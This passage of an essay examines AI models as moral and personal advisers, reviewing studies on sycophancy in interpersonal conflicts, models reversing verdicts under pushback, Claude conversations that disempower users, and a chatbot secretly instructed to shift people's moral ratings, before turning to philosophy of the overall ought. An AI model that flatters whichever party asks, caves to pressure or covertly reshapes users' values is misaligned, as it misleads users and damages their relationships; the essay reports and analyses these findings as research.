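On average, the models cleared both parties in 48% of the conflicts. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash did this least often, at 15%, followed by GPT-5 at 22%. Llama-8B, a small model from Meta, did it in 68%. In one conflict, a daughter refuses to help her mother after the mother told her, during an argument about birth control, "You know nothing, you are young and stupid." GPT-4o cleared whichever of them was asking. Gemini cleared the daughter and blamed the mother.

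Cheng and colleagues say that people would support only one side, whatever their values, but they did not test this. The forum's members read only one party's account, and might well have cleared some of the other parties if those people had written first. The forced choice is also a problem, because the forum has a separate verdict for conflicts in which nobody is to blame, and a model that reached this verdict could express it only by clearing both sides. Wang (2026), in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, also found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. Using only the faithful ones lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, though a substantial effect remained.

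Some of the inconsistency may come from how a story is told rather than from a tendency to please. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, kept each conflict the same and changed only its presentation. Small wording edits changed 7.5% of four older models' verdicts, while a different narrative voice changed 24.3%. Adding a line in which the narrator claimed to have done nothing wrong often backfired.

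In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) repeated the two-sided test on newer models, with 1,000 pairs of stories. They compared the interface that developers and researchers use with the consumer apps that most people use. The table gives the share of conflicts in which each model cleared both parties.

| Model | Developers' interface | Consumer app |
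|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

For three of the four models, the public got considerably more of this than researchers' usual method would have measured. Klem and Peters could not tell which features of the apps were responsible. They suspect the cause was instructions to be warm and supportive, though DeepSeek's result was in the opposite direction.

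More recent models vary widely in a related test. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, had models judge 240 short moral stories and then told them, fairly confidently, that the opposite verdict was right. This made Claude Sonnet 5 change its verdict about 26 percentage points more often than when nobody disagreed, and 92 points more often on ten stories where its own answers had been close to evenly split. Claude Opus 5 didn't yield at all. The experiments involved only one side of each story, so they don't show whether Opus 5 would clear both parties to a quarrel. But Sonnet 5's result on close cases is worrying, because people are more likely to ask for advice about those.

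Developers need not have intended any of this. Cheng and colleagues found that, in data used to train models on people's preferences, the preferred answers were more validating and less direct than the rejected ones. This could explain some of the sycophancy, but Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models at each stage of training and found that most of it was there before training on preferences. On general tests of sycophancy, the models scored at least 92% as high before that stage as after it.

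A model that sides with the asker fails the impartial observer's standard. The mother and daughter are asking about the same quarrel, so an observer's view of who was at fault can't depend on which of them is typing. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports another form of this failure, in which models judged an act differently when replying to the person who had done it than when assessing it independently.

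The forum's posters are asking whether they were in the wrong, which is a moral question, and Railton would use an impartial standard for it. A model that simply backs the asker leaves her mistakes in place, even when the question is about her own good. This might seem closer to the idealized-self standard because Nora and Sam can both correctly hear yes under that standard. But telling the mother that she did nothing wrong suits only the wishes she has now, and she might badly want to apologise if she knew how her words had sounded to her daughter.

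The two-sided test suits questions about blame, but it would work poorly for "Should I insist?" because a model that worked out what each spouse would want with full information could give the same two answers as a model that flattered them both. To distinguish the two models, a tester could mention a fact whose importance the asker has missed, such as a report that Nora's new employer is about to close the office, and see whether the advice changes while Nora stays just as keen.

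Flattering both sides also makes quarrels harder to settle. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes experiments in which people who got sycophantic advice about a conflict were less willing to repair it than people who got other advice, by 28% in hypothetical chats and 10% in live ones. The sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view, yet people trusted these answers more and were more inclined to ask for advice again. If Nora and Sam both got answers like these, each would probably be less ready to compromise when they finally talked.

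## What people want from an AI adviser, and what current systems do

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that people asked Claude what to do in their own lives in about 6% of conversations. Of these conversations, nearly 38,000 in all, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% about work and careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about personal finance. Ethics had its own category, but it shared the remaining quarter or so with parenting, law, spirituality and personal development.

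People may still ask moral questions often, because the researchers filed each conversation under its most prominent topic. They would probably have counted Ana's "Should I go?" as a career question even if she had been thinking only about her father.

In 22% of the conversations, people told Claude they had also turned to family, friends, professionals or other sources. Others said they were asking Claude because they couldn't find or afford a professional. Anthropic cites a study by the UK AI Security Institute in which people were very likely to follow an AI's guidance, even when a lot depended on it. But the transcripts end before anyone acts, so they can't show whose mind Claude changed.

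### Three advisers and a birthday party

People may ask a chatbot for advice without wanting it to agree with them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an adviser's recommendations from its reasons and tests which one people want to match their own values.

First, 121 adults in the United States and Britain completed a questionnaire containing 21 short descriptions of people. They rated how similar they were to each person described, and their answers gave them scores on several basic values, including benevolence (care for and loyalty to people one is close to) and achievement (personal success).

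The participants then read eight dilemmas, written as messages to a chatbot. Four set concern for others against success:

- taking a better-paid job at a company with questionable ethics;
- writing a feature about a band whose singer faces credible allegations;
- going to a best friend's thirtieth birthday party or preparing for a presentation;
- playing the piano for free at a friend's fundraiser.

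The other four set independence against security or other people's expectations. A painter's parents want their child to get a conventional job, a boss insists on paying for dinner, a fitness instructor is losing clients to trainers who promise a fashionable figure, and a finance executive with two children is considering an art residency.

In the birthday dilemma, the asker's friend Maya is anxious about her party and has always turned up for the asker's big moments. The asker is burned out and behind on a presentation for Monday. If a participant had scored higher on benevolence than on achievement, Park and colleagues treated going to the party as the option her values favoured. She saw longer versions of these three replies and chose which adviser she would want to ask about a decision like this. The last column gives each adviser's share of choices across all participants and dilemmas.

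| What the adviser shared with her | Recommendation | Reason | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and reasons | Go to the party | Maya needs a friend beside her | 31% |
| Decision only | Go to the party | Keeping a demanding commitment builds a reputation | 29% |
| Reasons only | Stay home and work | An exhausted guest can't give Maya proper attention | 40% |

For someone who cared more about achievement, the recommendations were the other way round.

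The most popular adviser therefore appealed to the participant's own values to argue for the option those values seemed to count against. Park and colleagues suggest that people may like to hear an alternative, as from a devil's advocate, if it appeals to something they care about. This result is encouraging for anyone who wants advisers to start from the asker's concerns, and a little surprising given how much people like flattering answers.

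But the two advisers who recommended the party did about equally well. If people simply wanted reasons drawn from their own values, the one who talked about Maya should have done better than the one who talked about reputation. Participants may not have noticed the difference, since readers in an earlier check of the materials gave an average of only 3 out of 5 when rating how different the reasons were between replies that recommended the same thing.

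The 40% may also have a simpler explanation. Park and colleagues used the questionnaire to infer which option each participant favoured, but didn't ask participants what they would do. Suppose the inference was wrong 40% of the time, and participants ignored the reasons and chose an adviser who recommended what they already wanted to do. The only adviser recommending the option they supposedly didn't favour would then get 40% of the choices, and the other two would get 30% each, which almost exactly matches the results.

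Park and colleagues acknowledge that people's decisions may not match their measured values. A fourth adviser, who shared neither the participant's decision nor her reasons, would have helped distinguish the explanations. If only recommendations mattered, that adviser would have received about half of the 40%. The researchers had written replies suitable for this adviser, but showed each participant only three.

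Even if the more interesting explanation is right, the experiment doesn't measure what people's idealized selves would want. The questionnaire recorded how participants saw themselves that day. Nobody gave them more facts, corrected their reasoning or helped them imagine the party, and with that help, some might have ranked their values differently. They were also choosing whom to ask, and people can prefer an adviser whose advice is wrong.

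The replies also show why a ranking of someone's values isn't enough to advise them. Concern for Maya is a reason to go if she would feel abandoned, but a reason to stay home if she would rather have a proper evening together next week. An idealized self would know which was true, but the questionnaire couldn't reveal it.

GPT-5.5 wrote the replies, arguing from each value for both options. When a reply used a value to support the less obvious option, readers still recognised the intended value 88% of the time. So if a chatbot tells Ana that loving her father is a reason to leave him, its appeal to love is poor evidence that it has worked out what she would want, because it could probably have written an equally loving case for staying.

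Ana's dilemma would not have qualified for the experiment. Park and colleagues used a theory that arranges values in a circle, and kept only dilemmas between values on opposite sides. Benevolence is next to universalism, which is concern for everyone's welfare. Yet a devoted daughter and an impartial observer may disagree about how to balance the two. Of the initial 200 everyday dilemmas, 22 set benevolence against universalism, and the rule excluded all of them from the final eight. The results therefore don't show which adviser people would choose when their family's interests conflict with strangers'.

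### Letting the adviser act

In the last part of the experiment, participants chose which of the same advisers, if any, they would use for six new tasks. Three involved personal messages: handling a conflict with someone close, answering a hostile public comment and making an apology. The others were dividing a charitable donation, screening job candidates and moderating online content.

Participants refused to consult any adviser in 12% of cases, but refused to let any of them act in 38%. These figures are fairly comparable because the tasks were the same. Participants also turned down help drafting a message to a friend in 27% of cases, though those messages concerned different situations.

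Participants refused to let an adviser act about as often on decisions that affect others (40%) as on their own correspondence (37%). Their values made more difference to whether they let it draft. The third of participants whose competing values were closest in strength refused drafting in 16% of choices, compared with 41% for the third who ranked one value furthest above the other.

In this part, participants no longer preferred the adviser who shared only their reasons. Their choices shifted towards the adviser who shared both their decision and their reasons, although no adviser became a clear favourite. Park and colleagues can't attribute this change to the advisers' greater power, because participants also had to choose an adviser without seeing what each would say.

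All of these choices were hypothetical, but the refusals suggest that Ana may want to hear what an adviser thinks about her father and still make the decision herself. A comparison of options can miss this preference. Her idealized self could also want her to make the decision, even if the adviser would have chosen the same option.

### Users who hand over the judgement

Some people hand over their decisions to AI. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values.

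In its account of the research, Anthropic gives the example of someone deciding whether to quit a job. Claude could mislead them about how well they would suit other roles. It could lead them to weigh pay or job titles above the creative work they really care about. Or it could draft a cover letter that leaves out their actual motives, and they could send it unchanged.

Readers can rarely tell from a transcript what someone's values really are, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured whether a conversation had the *potential* to disempower the user. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as help with coding, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human rater's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale, and the researchers warn against treating the rates as precise.

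About 1 in 1,300 conversations had the potential to severely distort the user's beliefs, 1 in 2,100 their value judgements, and 1 in 6,000 their actions. Mild potential was much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind of distortion. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about education and careers. Many education and career conversations were presumably about coursework and CVs, where little depends on anyone's deepest values.

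In the worst conversations about relationships, Claude called users' partners "narcissistic" or "manipulative" and told users to leave, without helping them work out what they wanted from love or commitment. It made similar judgments about workplace conflicts and legal disputes, sometimes dividing the blame into percentages. Careers came up mainly in another pattern, in which Claude wrote users' interview answers or planned their next moves in full, and users accepted these with little change.

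Users generally asked "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?" and seldom argued with the reply. Claude erred by going along with them too readily.

Calling a user's husband a narcissist after hearing only her side fails by either standard, because an impartial observer and her idealized self would both know his side too. But a firm moral answer isn't always a failure, although Sharma and colleagues, in one test, counted a direct answer as disempowering when a user had left a value judgement to Claude. They preferred replies that declined to answer, asked for the user's consent or referred the user back to her own values.

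This makes sense for "Should I marry him?" It seems less suited to "Was it wrong to read his letters?", because the answer depends on what she owed him as well as what she values. If she doesn't much value other people's privacy, asking her to reflect on her own values may not lead her to consider him at all.

The study's first filter was also meant to remove conversations in which users showed malicious intent, because Sharma and colleagues think Claude should not empower people to do harm. The study would therefore not count Caligula as a victim if Claude refused to help him.

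### What the users did next

About 270 of the 1.5 million conversations contained signs that a user had already acted against their own values. Typically, they had sent a partner, an ex or a relative a message that Claude had drafted, and regretted it. Sharma and colleagues give "it wasn't me" as a typical phrase. Roughly 720 conversations contained signs that a user had adopted a false belief and, in some cases, had ended relationships or confronted people because of it. The true numbers are probably higher, since someone who regrets taking a chatbot's advice has no particular reason to go back and say so.

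Regret would also be a poor way to find the worst cases. Most of the people who had come to believe in conspiracies against them kept those beliefs, and such users still tended to rate their conversations favourably. Sidgwick's objection to testing a choice by later regret applies here, because the conversation may have removed the beliefs that would have led users to regret it.

In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, not just those involving delusions, got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were below average when users had apparently acted against their values, which is unsurprising because the researchers treated regret as one sign of this.

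Companies often train chatbots with a preference model, which predicts which answers people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 conversations designed to tempt Claude into disempowering replies, generated many replies to each, and used the preference model to pick the best. This didn't much change how often the replies were disempowering. So the preference model didn't favour disempowering replies, even though users seemed to like them, but training Claude with it wouldn't have eliminated them either.

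These findings come from older models. About 60% of the December conversations used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later versions flatter people less when they ask about relationships. But in the conversations that users rated, the potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether Claude had changed, its users had changed, or people had become more willing to confide in it.

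### Advice that changes what the asker values

An adviser that keeps to the user's values can still go wrong if earlier conversations have changed those values. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) deliberately tried to cause such changes in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of various acts from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting his relative even though she performs poorly.

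Each participant then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to argue for a more lenient view of any act the participant had rated above 5 and a stricter view of any rated below 5. A control chatbot discussed four other acts without bringing up morality. Participants rated the acts again immediately afterwards, and 47 of them did so once more about two weeks later.

| What the chatbot did | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
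|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Avoided moral discussion (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Participants' views on how severely to punish the acts changed much less consistently.

The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, which is a reason for caution because extreme ratings tend to drift that way on a second attempt even without any argument. Ratings of the control acts started near the middle, so they had little room to drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation, but a stronger design would also have pushed some people towards the extremes.

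They also conclude that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them. Their evidence is that participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing. This evidence is indirect, since people can like a speaker even when they realise he is trying to persuade them.

The experiment shows what a short conversation can do, not what usually happens, because ordinary chatbots are not instructed to change anyone's view of nepotism. It also does not show whether participants changed their minds for good reasons. Brandt would have asked whether the chatbot gave them relevant facts or merely influenced them with evaluative language. Either could change an opinion for two weeks, but the new opinion might survive cognitive psychotherapy only if it came from the facts.

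This is a practical problem for any adviser that learns its users' values from past conversations. Suppose a chatbot persuades Ana that grown children owe their parents very little. If it later advises her "in line with her values", its advice is partly based on a view it gave her. Ana's idealized self would have to know where that view came from.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) to train Claude and to describe how it should behave. The document asks Claude to consider several things when it helps someone, including the person's immediate desires and the final goals behind a request. Lonnie's immediate desire is for a glass of milk, but his final goal is to feel better, so an adviser who considers that goal will probably mention clear liquids. This is only a step towards Lonnie-Plus, because a person's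 present goals can themselves depend on mistakes.

Claude should also give weight to the user's long-term flourishing, out of care and without paternalism or dishonesty. This is very close to Darwall's account of a person's good. It raises the same difficulty as the case of Ana's loving but cautious aunt, because an adviser that cares about Ana still needs some view of what would be good for her.

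Under the provision on autonomy, Claude should respect a user's right to make decisions about matters within their "own life and purview". Askell and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is wrong. Claude may voice its concerns, but should then fix it the user's way. Similarly, it could tell Ana that she would probably be happier at home and then help her write to accept the job. This resembles the respect that Darwall distinguishes from care.

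Askell and colleagues also want Claude to treat people as adults who can decide what is good for them. Railton would agree only up to a point. An adviser who noticed that someone had overlooked one of their basic interests would have to judge how strongly to raise it.

The constitution comes closest to an impartial observer in how it treats third parties. Askell and colleagues distinguish the people Claude acts for, such as Ana, from others whose interests it should take into account, such as her father. They also rank being ethical above being helpful, though Claude is supposed to weigh the two together rather than use helpfulness only to break ties. None of this requires Claude to count everyone equally, as Hutcheson's spectator would.

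Where Ana works is within her own "purview," but whether her father has company on Sundays is partly his business. If Claude treats the whole decision as hers, it may mention him once and then help with whatever she prefers. It has more reason to keep bringing him up if it thinks he, too, has a claim to be cared for.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as the company's formal framework for how models behave. According to *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), it covers conflicting instructions, risky situations and sensitive topics, and includes default rules about honesty, facts and personality. Rules about honesty help under both standards, because Ana can't work out what she would want with full information, or what an impartial person would approve of, if her adviser misleads her.

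Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as these documents require. Guo and Wolfe call the Model Spec a "north star" and describe tests of how closely OpenAI's models follow it. Askell and colleagues warn that Claude may fall short of the constitution.

### Finding out how much a model counts the father

Testers could find out which way a model leans by changing Ana's case a little at a time. In the earlier figures, going would raise her welfare by 4 and lower her father's by 6. Suppose a model at first tells her to stay, and the tester gradually increases the number of strangers she could help until it tells her to go. If their total gain has reached 8 by then, the two sides balance when the father's loss gets a weight of 2:

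*4 + 8 = 2 × 6*

The model would then be counting her father's welfare twice as much as Ana's or the strangers'. A model that counted everyone equally would have told her to go as soon as the strangers gained more than 2. The calculation assumes the model gives Ana and the strangers equal weight, so the tester would also have to vary Ana's gain.

The next step would be to ask the model on behalf of Ben, who isn't close to his father. If the model changes its advice at the same point for Ben, it is probably applying a fixed view about what children owe their parents. If it tells Ben to go even when no strangers would benefit, it is probably following the asker's own attachments, as an adviser would when trying to work out what Ben's idealized self wants.

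A real test would describe people and illnesses instead of units of welfare, and would need several versions of each story. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that changing only the narrative voice could alter a model's verdict, so using one version of Ana's story might measure the model's response to her prose style as much as its view of her father.

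## Must an answerer first decide what kind of question it has been asked?

A tester might find that a model counts Ana's father twice as much as Ana and still not know whether that is a mistake. The weight may be about right if Ana is asking what she owes him, but much too high if she is asking whether the job would suit her. The classify-first view therefore requires the model to decide which question she is asking before it chooses a standard.

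### The case for deciding

Case (2016), in *Normative Pluralism Worthy of the Name Is False*, imagines an employee who could report an unethical boss to the authorities. Reporting him would be right, but he may take revenge, so keeping quiet would be safer. Suppose she asks an adviser, "Should I report him?" The adviser works out what her idealized self would want for her own sake, and answers no. That may be true of her interests. But if she wanted to know whether keeping quiet would be wrong, the adviser has answered a different question, and she will probably take his answer as permission to keep quiet.

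The opposite mistake is just as easy. Another employee may already know that reporting the boss would be right, and want to know how badly it could go for her. An adviser who consults an impartial observer will tell her to report him, but not how likely she is to keep her job.

The argument assumes that "Should I?" can be a question about what is right or about what is good for the person asking, and that a different judge settles each. Railton, for one, accepted something close to both assumptions. But they support a slightly weaker conclusion than the view that an adviser must classify the question first. Suppose the authorities protect informants and pay them well, so that reporting the boss is both right and good for the employee. An adviser who has checked both standards can answer yes without knowing which question she meant. So he could work out both verdicts first and classify the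 question only if they differ. If they differ and he gives her only one, he has chosen which question to answer, even if he didn't notice.

### Questions that are both

Ana's question is about both her career and her father, and most questions that keep people awake are probably like it. In a smaller example from Brown, a relative makes a derogatory remark at a family dinner without meaning any harm. One guest has a moral reason to object, because letting such remarks pass makes them seem normal. But objecting would be awkward for him, and he knows how much the dinner matters to the host. Brown suggests that the guest's relationship with the host may give him a reason to keep quiet that is neither moral nor prudential, which an adviser who recognized only those two categories could not classify.

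It is also hard to say which reasons are moral. Darwall points out that people can have a reason regardless of what they want without its being a moral one. If knowledge is worth pursuing for its own sake, everybody has some reason to pursue it, but people who don't bother do nothing wrong. Likewise, a child who wants one marshmallow now may have a prudential reason to wait for a bigger treat. Darwall proposes that a reason is moral if it tends to make an act obligatory. If that is right, an adviser can't sort Ana's reasons until he has some idea of what she might be obliged to do.

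A defender of classifying can reply that "both" is a classification too. The adviser can tell the guest that objecting would be right, that it would make the guest's evening unpleasant, and that the host would mind. The adviser doesn't have to label every reason, as long as he doesn't present an answer to one question as the answer to another. This seems a good reply, although it gives the guest several answers when he may have wanted one.

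Elizabeth Harman would object to giving separate moral and prudential answers. She accepts that some facts about what people ought to do are distinctively moral and others distinctively prudential, but denies that the two kinds ever conflict. If she is right, it is never true that the guest morally ought to speak up but prudentially ought to keep quiet, so an adviser who told him this would be wrong. The adviser could still tell him that he ought to speak up and that he won't enjoy it.

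### Whether "private" is a moral label

Suppose an adviser treats Ana's question as a private one about her career and leaves her father out. The adviser seems to have decided that a daughter may choose where to live without considering her father's claims on her. That is a moral view, so he apparently used a moral standard before choosing any standard.

This objection combines two judgments that an adviser can make separately. "Ana is asking whether she would enjoy the job" is a claim about what she means, and her own words are evidence for or against it. "Where Ana lives is nobody else's business" is a moral claim. Philosophers have had a similar argument about their own work. According to the Aristotelian Society volume that reprints Jones's essay, Mary Midgley thought that moral philosophers should be impartial about the views they examine and admit where they stand, rather than try to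 be neutral. Roger Crisp replies that some choices of method can rest on what helps people find the truth, which may leave room for a kind of neutrality. Working out what Ana means seems to allow this.

But once the adviser understands the question, he still has to decide how to respond. A decent adviser wouldn't help Caligula, however clearly he put his question. If the employee asks only whether reporting her boss would be risky, her adviser has to decide whether to mention the people the boss is cheating. The adviser then faces his own "What should I do?", and it is a moral question. Anthropic's rule that Claude should respect decisions within a user's "own life and purview" requires similar judgments about where that purview ends.

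So an adviser can't escape moral judgment by classifying questions. But the standard he needs is for his own conduct, and he can apply it while still answering the employee's question as one about risk.

### The question neither standard answers

Judith Jarvis Thomson, whom Baker quotes, describes a sick man named Alfred whose only cure is a medicine that tastes awful. He asks his friends whether he ought to take it. They reply that he ought not to in the sense of "ought" that concerns enjoyment, but ought to in the sense that concerns his own good. Thomson thinks Alfred will probably just ask again, "But ought I take it?"

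Ana could do the same after an adviser has told her that the job would be good for her and that she owes it to her father to stay. She wants to know what she ought to do overall. An impartial observer's approval would settle that if morality always came first. Darwall comes close to this view, holding that nobody ever has sufficient reason to do what is morally wrong all things considered. Her idealized self could settle it by weighing everything she cares about, but people who think Ben owes his father something won't accept the same test for him. Asking for a judge who takes everything into account isn't enough either because, as Baker observes, exactly the same facts could count in two systems but carry different weight in each.

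David Copp doubts that there is any overall ought. In his example, Gyges has a ring that makes him invisible, and could use it to murder the king and take his place. The murder would make Gyges much better off, but it would be wrong. Suppose a third standard, called Reason, outranks both morality and self-interest and rules out the murder. Coming first by its own measure isn't enough to make Reason the highest standard, because morality and self-interest also come first by their own measures. If Reason comes first by some further standard, that standard must have more authority than Reason, so Reason isn't the highest.

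Brown reports two replies from Owen McLeod. The first is that a standard for ranking other standards does a different job from a standard for choosing acts, so each could be the highest of its kind. The second is that perhaps Reason comes first and nothing explains why. Baker concedes that philosophers who already accept unexplained facts about reasons would not be accepting much more by accepting this one. The first reply is harder to defend, because people can ask what gives the ranking standard its authority, and then ask the same about whatever does. According to Brown, Dale Dorsey calls this regress "problematic in the extreme", while David Killoren thinks it may be harmless.

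Evan Tiffany reaches Copp's conclusion by considering the variety of reasons people give for what they do, which include their desires, the law, good manners and beauty as well as morality. Psychologists can study how somebody combines these reasons, but she can ask how she *should* combine them only from some standpoint, such as the moral one, and Tiffany sees no reason to treat any standpoint as final. Tiffany thinks people can still side with morality, just as a hockey fan can support the Vancouver Canucks without believing that a deep truth justifies doing so.

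Baker objects instead that nobody can say what an overall ought would be. Gyges already had too many oughts, so another one will help only if it has some special standing. Philosophers say that it overrides the others, or that it is what he *really* ought to do. Baker dismisses this as metaphor and mere emphasis. If the claim is that Gyges ought to follow the new ought, we need to know in which sense of "ought". If the claim is that the new ought will move him to act, a strong desire could do that too.

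One could define the overall ought more simply as what all of a person's reasons favour together, including moral and prudential ones. Baker admits that this definition is clear but thinks it has bizarre results. Etiquette and the Mafia's code of silence both give people reasons of a sort. If all such reasons count, a gangster has some genuine reason to torture an informer. If only some count, anyone who uses the definition has to explain what is special about those.

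Case raises a similar problem for the sceptics. If every coherent set of rules gives people reasons, so does the constitution of the Satanic Grave Robbers Society, an example borrowed from Dorsey. Every standard also has an opposite, as rudeness is the opposite of etiquette. People would then have endless reasons on both sides of every choice, and no fact could make any difference to what they should do. Case compares this with Burmese opponents of British rule, who called each other "Thakin", or "master", the title British officers demanded for themselves, so that it no longer set anyone apart. A sceptic could reply that only some standards give people reasons, but would then have to explain why morality does and grave robbing doesn't. Case thinks this is hard to do without relying on facts about what people just plain ought to do.

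Brown defends the overall ought by describing what people use it for. *The Fragmentation of Authoritative Normativity* (McPherson and Plunkett 2024) repeats an example of Tristram McPherson's that shows this use. Someone concludes that morality requires her to stay and help, while prudence favours taking the money and running. She then asks what she ought to do, given all this. She could toss a coin, but she wants to choose non-arbitrarily. On Brown's account, the overall ought is the concept people use to settle such questions non-arbitrarily. The moral ought is narrower, and concerns what she ought to do if only moral considerations counted. Neither a moral nor a prudential verdict commits her to acting on it, so the two are not rival authorities whose conflict a third must resolve.

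This is a good answer to the charge of table-thumping. But Brown has mainly described the role an overall ought would play, which doesn't show that anything fills that role. To show that something does, Brown relies on the theory that a concept's role determines what the concept is about, and grants that some philosophers would reject this. McPherson and Plunkett raise another possibility, without endorsing it: several notions of the overall ought could fit the role equally well and still give conflicting verdicts. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, doubts that even knowing the overall verdict would be enough, because a person could know as a matter of fact what she ought to do and still have to settle what to do.

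### What an adviser could truthfully say

Suppose moving would be good for Ana but leaving her father would be wrong, and her adviser knows both. She asks the adviser, "But what should I do?" What he can truthfully reply depends on who is right about the overall ought.

| If this is right | A truthful reply |
|---|---|
| No overall ought exists (Copp, Tiffany, Baker) | "Going would be better for you, and staying would be right. No further fact decides between them." |
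| One exists (Brown, McLeod, Dorsey) | Depending on the facts, "Stay", "Go", "Either is fine", or "This is a real dilemma" |
| People always have sufficient reason to follow either of Sidgwick's principles (Derek Parfit's reading of Sidgwick) | "You may do either." |
| Several overall oughts exist and conflict | "You ought to stay in one sense and go in another, and neither sense has a better claim to be the overall one." |

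If no overall ought exists, the adviser would be saying something false, or at best unclear, if he told Ana what she *really* ought to do. He can still be useful. Baker compares asking for advice to asking a friend where to eat, hoping she will suggest a restaurant that appeals to you as soon as she mentions it. Ana may similarly hope the adviser will suggest a way of weighing her father against the job that is new to her and that she will want to adopt. The adviser could also say that he would stay if he were in her place, and try to persuade her to agree. But he should then make it clear that he is trying to win her over to his view, especially if he is a chatbot having the same conversation with thousands of people in her position.

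If an overall ought exists, an adviser can tell Ana, "I think you should stay, but I'm not sure." A sceptic about the overall ought can be unsure what is good for her or what she owes her father, but not which verdict wins overall, because he thinks there is no fact about that. An adviser who doesn't know whether the sceptics are right can still safely give her the two separate verdicts, although Harman would deny that they amount to a conflict between two oughts.

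### Alternatives to deciding silently

An adviser could decide silently what Ana is asking, but he has other options. The table shows what she might hear under each policy.

| Policy | Reply to Ana |
|---|---|
| Silently treat it as a career question | "Go. The job would suit you." |
| Ask her | "Are you wondering whether you'd be happy there, or whether it would be wrong to leave your father?" |
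| Answer under both standards | "You'd probably be happier there, but I think you'd be letting him down." |
| Use her own standard, within moral limits | "You've said you owe a parent more than strangers, so stay." |
| Use an impartial observer for everything | "Go", if the observer adds up welfare; "Stay", if he disapproves of children leaving sick parents |
| Use the idealized self for everything | "Stay" (but "Go" to Ben) |

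*Pluralistic Moral Reductionism*, a forum post, describes a strict version of asking people what they mean. When someone wants to know whether we ought to give half our income to efficient charities, a character called the Austere Metaethicist replies, "What do you mean by 'ought'?" He then answers according to whatever definition he gets. One person gives him a definition very close to Railton's account of moral rightness, which most people could not do. Ana would find the question in the table easier. She might still choose the question whose answer she expects to like, or say that she only wants to know what to do.

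An adviser who answers under both standards doesn't have to guess what she meant. She can also reject one answer and keep the other, for instance if he has misjudged what her father expects. But he needs a view about what she owes her father. Also, someone choosing between two laptops doesn't want to hear from an impartial observer.

Moral limits matter a great deal when Gyges asks for advice but hardly at all when Ana does. Giubilini and Savulescu's filters would rule out the murder, but not leaving a sick father. Their panel of experts could add a limit against neglecting one's parents, but the panel would then have answered the moral question for Ana and Ben before either asked it.

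An adviser who uses one standard for everything never has to classify a question, but either standard handles some questions badly. An observer who judges only whether conduct is acceptable has little to tell the professor choosing between Harvard and Los Angeles. The idealized self would excuse both Ben and Caligula. An adviser who chooses the observer must also decide which observer to use, and in Ana's case that choice changes the answer.

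Answering a question like hers under both standards seems best, because the verdicts differ and both matter to her. Asking for clarification first makes more sense when the adviser can't tell whether the choice affects other people, or when giving both answers would sound like an accusation.

### Putting a price on each mistake

Sometimes an adviser has room for only one answer, and has to guess which question he faces or ask. Suppose that treating a moral question as private costs 10, because the asker may do something wrong that she was trying to avoid. Treating a private question as moral costs 4, because she gets a lecture and no help. Let *p* be the chance that her question is moral. The adviser's expected costs are then:

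*Using the idealized self: 10p*

*Using the impartial observer: 4(1 − p)*

The observer is the better choice when 10*p* > 4(1 − *p*), or when *p* is greater than 4/14 (about 0.29). So the adviser should sometimes use the moral standard even when he thinks the question is probably private.

Now suppose that he can ask a clarifying question, which always resolves the doubt but involves a loss of 1 in time and irritation. Asking is better than using the idealized self when 10*p* is more than 1, which means *p* is above 0.1. It is better than using the observer when 4(1 − *p*) is more than 1, which means *p* is below 0.75. He should therefore ask when *p* is between 0.1 and 0.75.

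| Chance that the question is moral | Cost of using the idealized self | Cost of using the observer | Cost of asking | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 1 | Idealized self |
| 0.2 | 2 | 3.2 | 1 | Ask |
| 0.4 | 4 | 2.4 | 1 | Ask |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0.8 | 1 | Observer |

Real people don't always know what they meant. If only half of them could say, and the adviser learned nothing from the rest, asking would be worthwhile only when *p* was between 0.2 and 0.5. If fewer than 35% could say, asking would never be worthwhile. The calculation also assumes that a question is either moral or private. Ana's is both, so an answer based on either guess would leave out something she wanted to know.

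### Who sets the prices?

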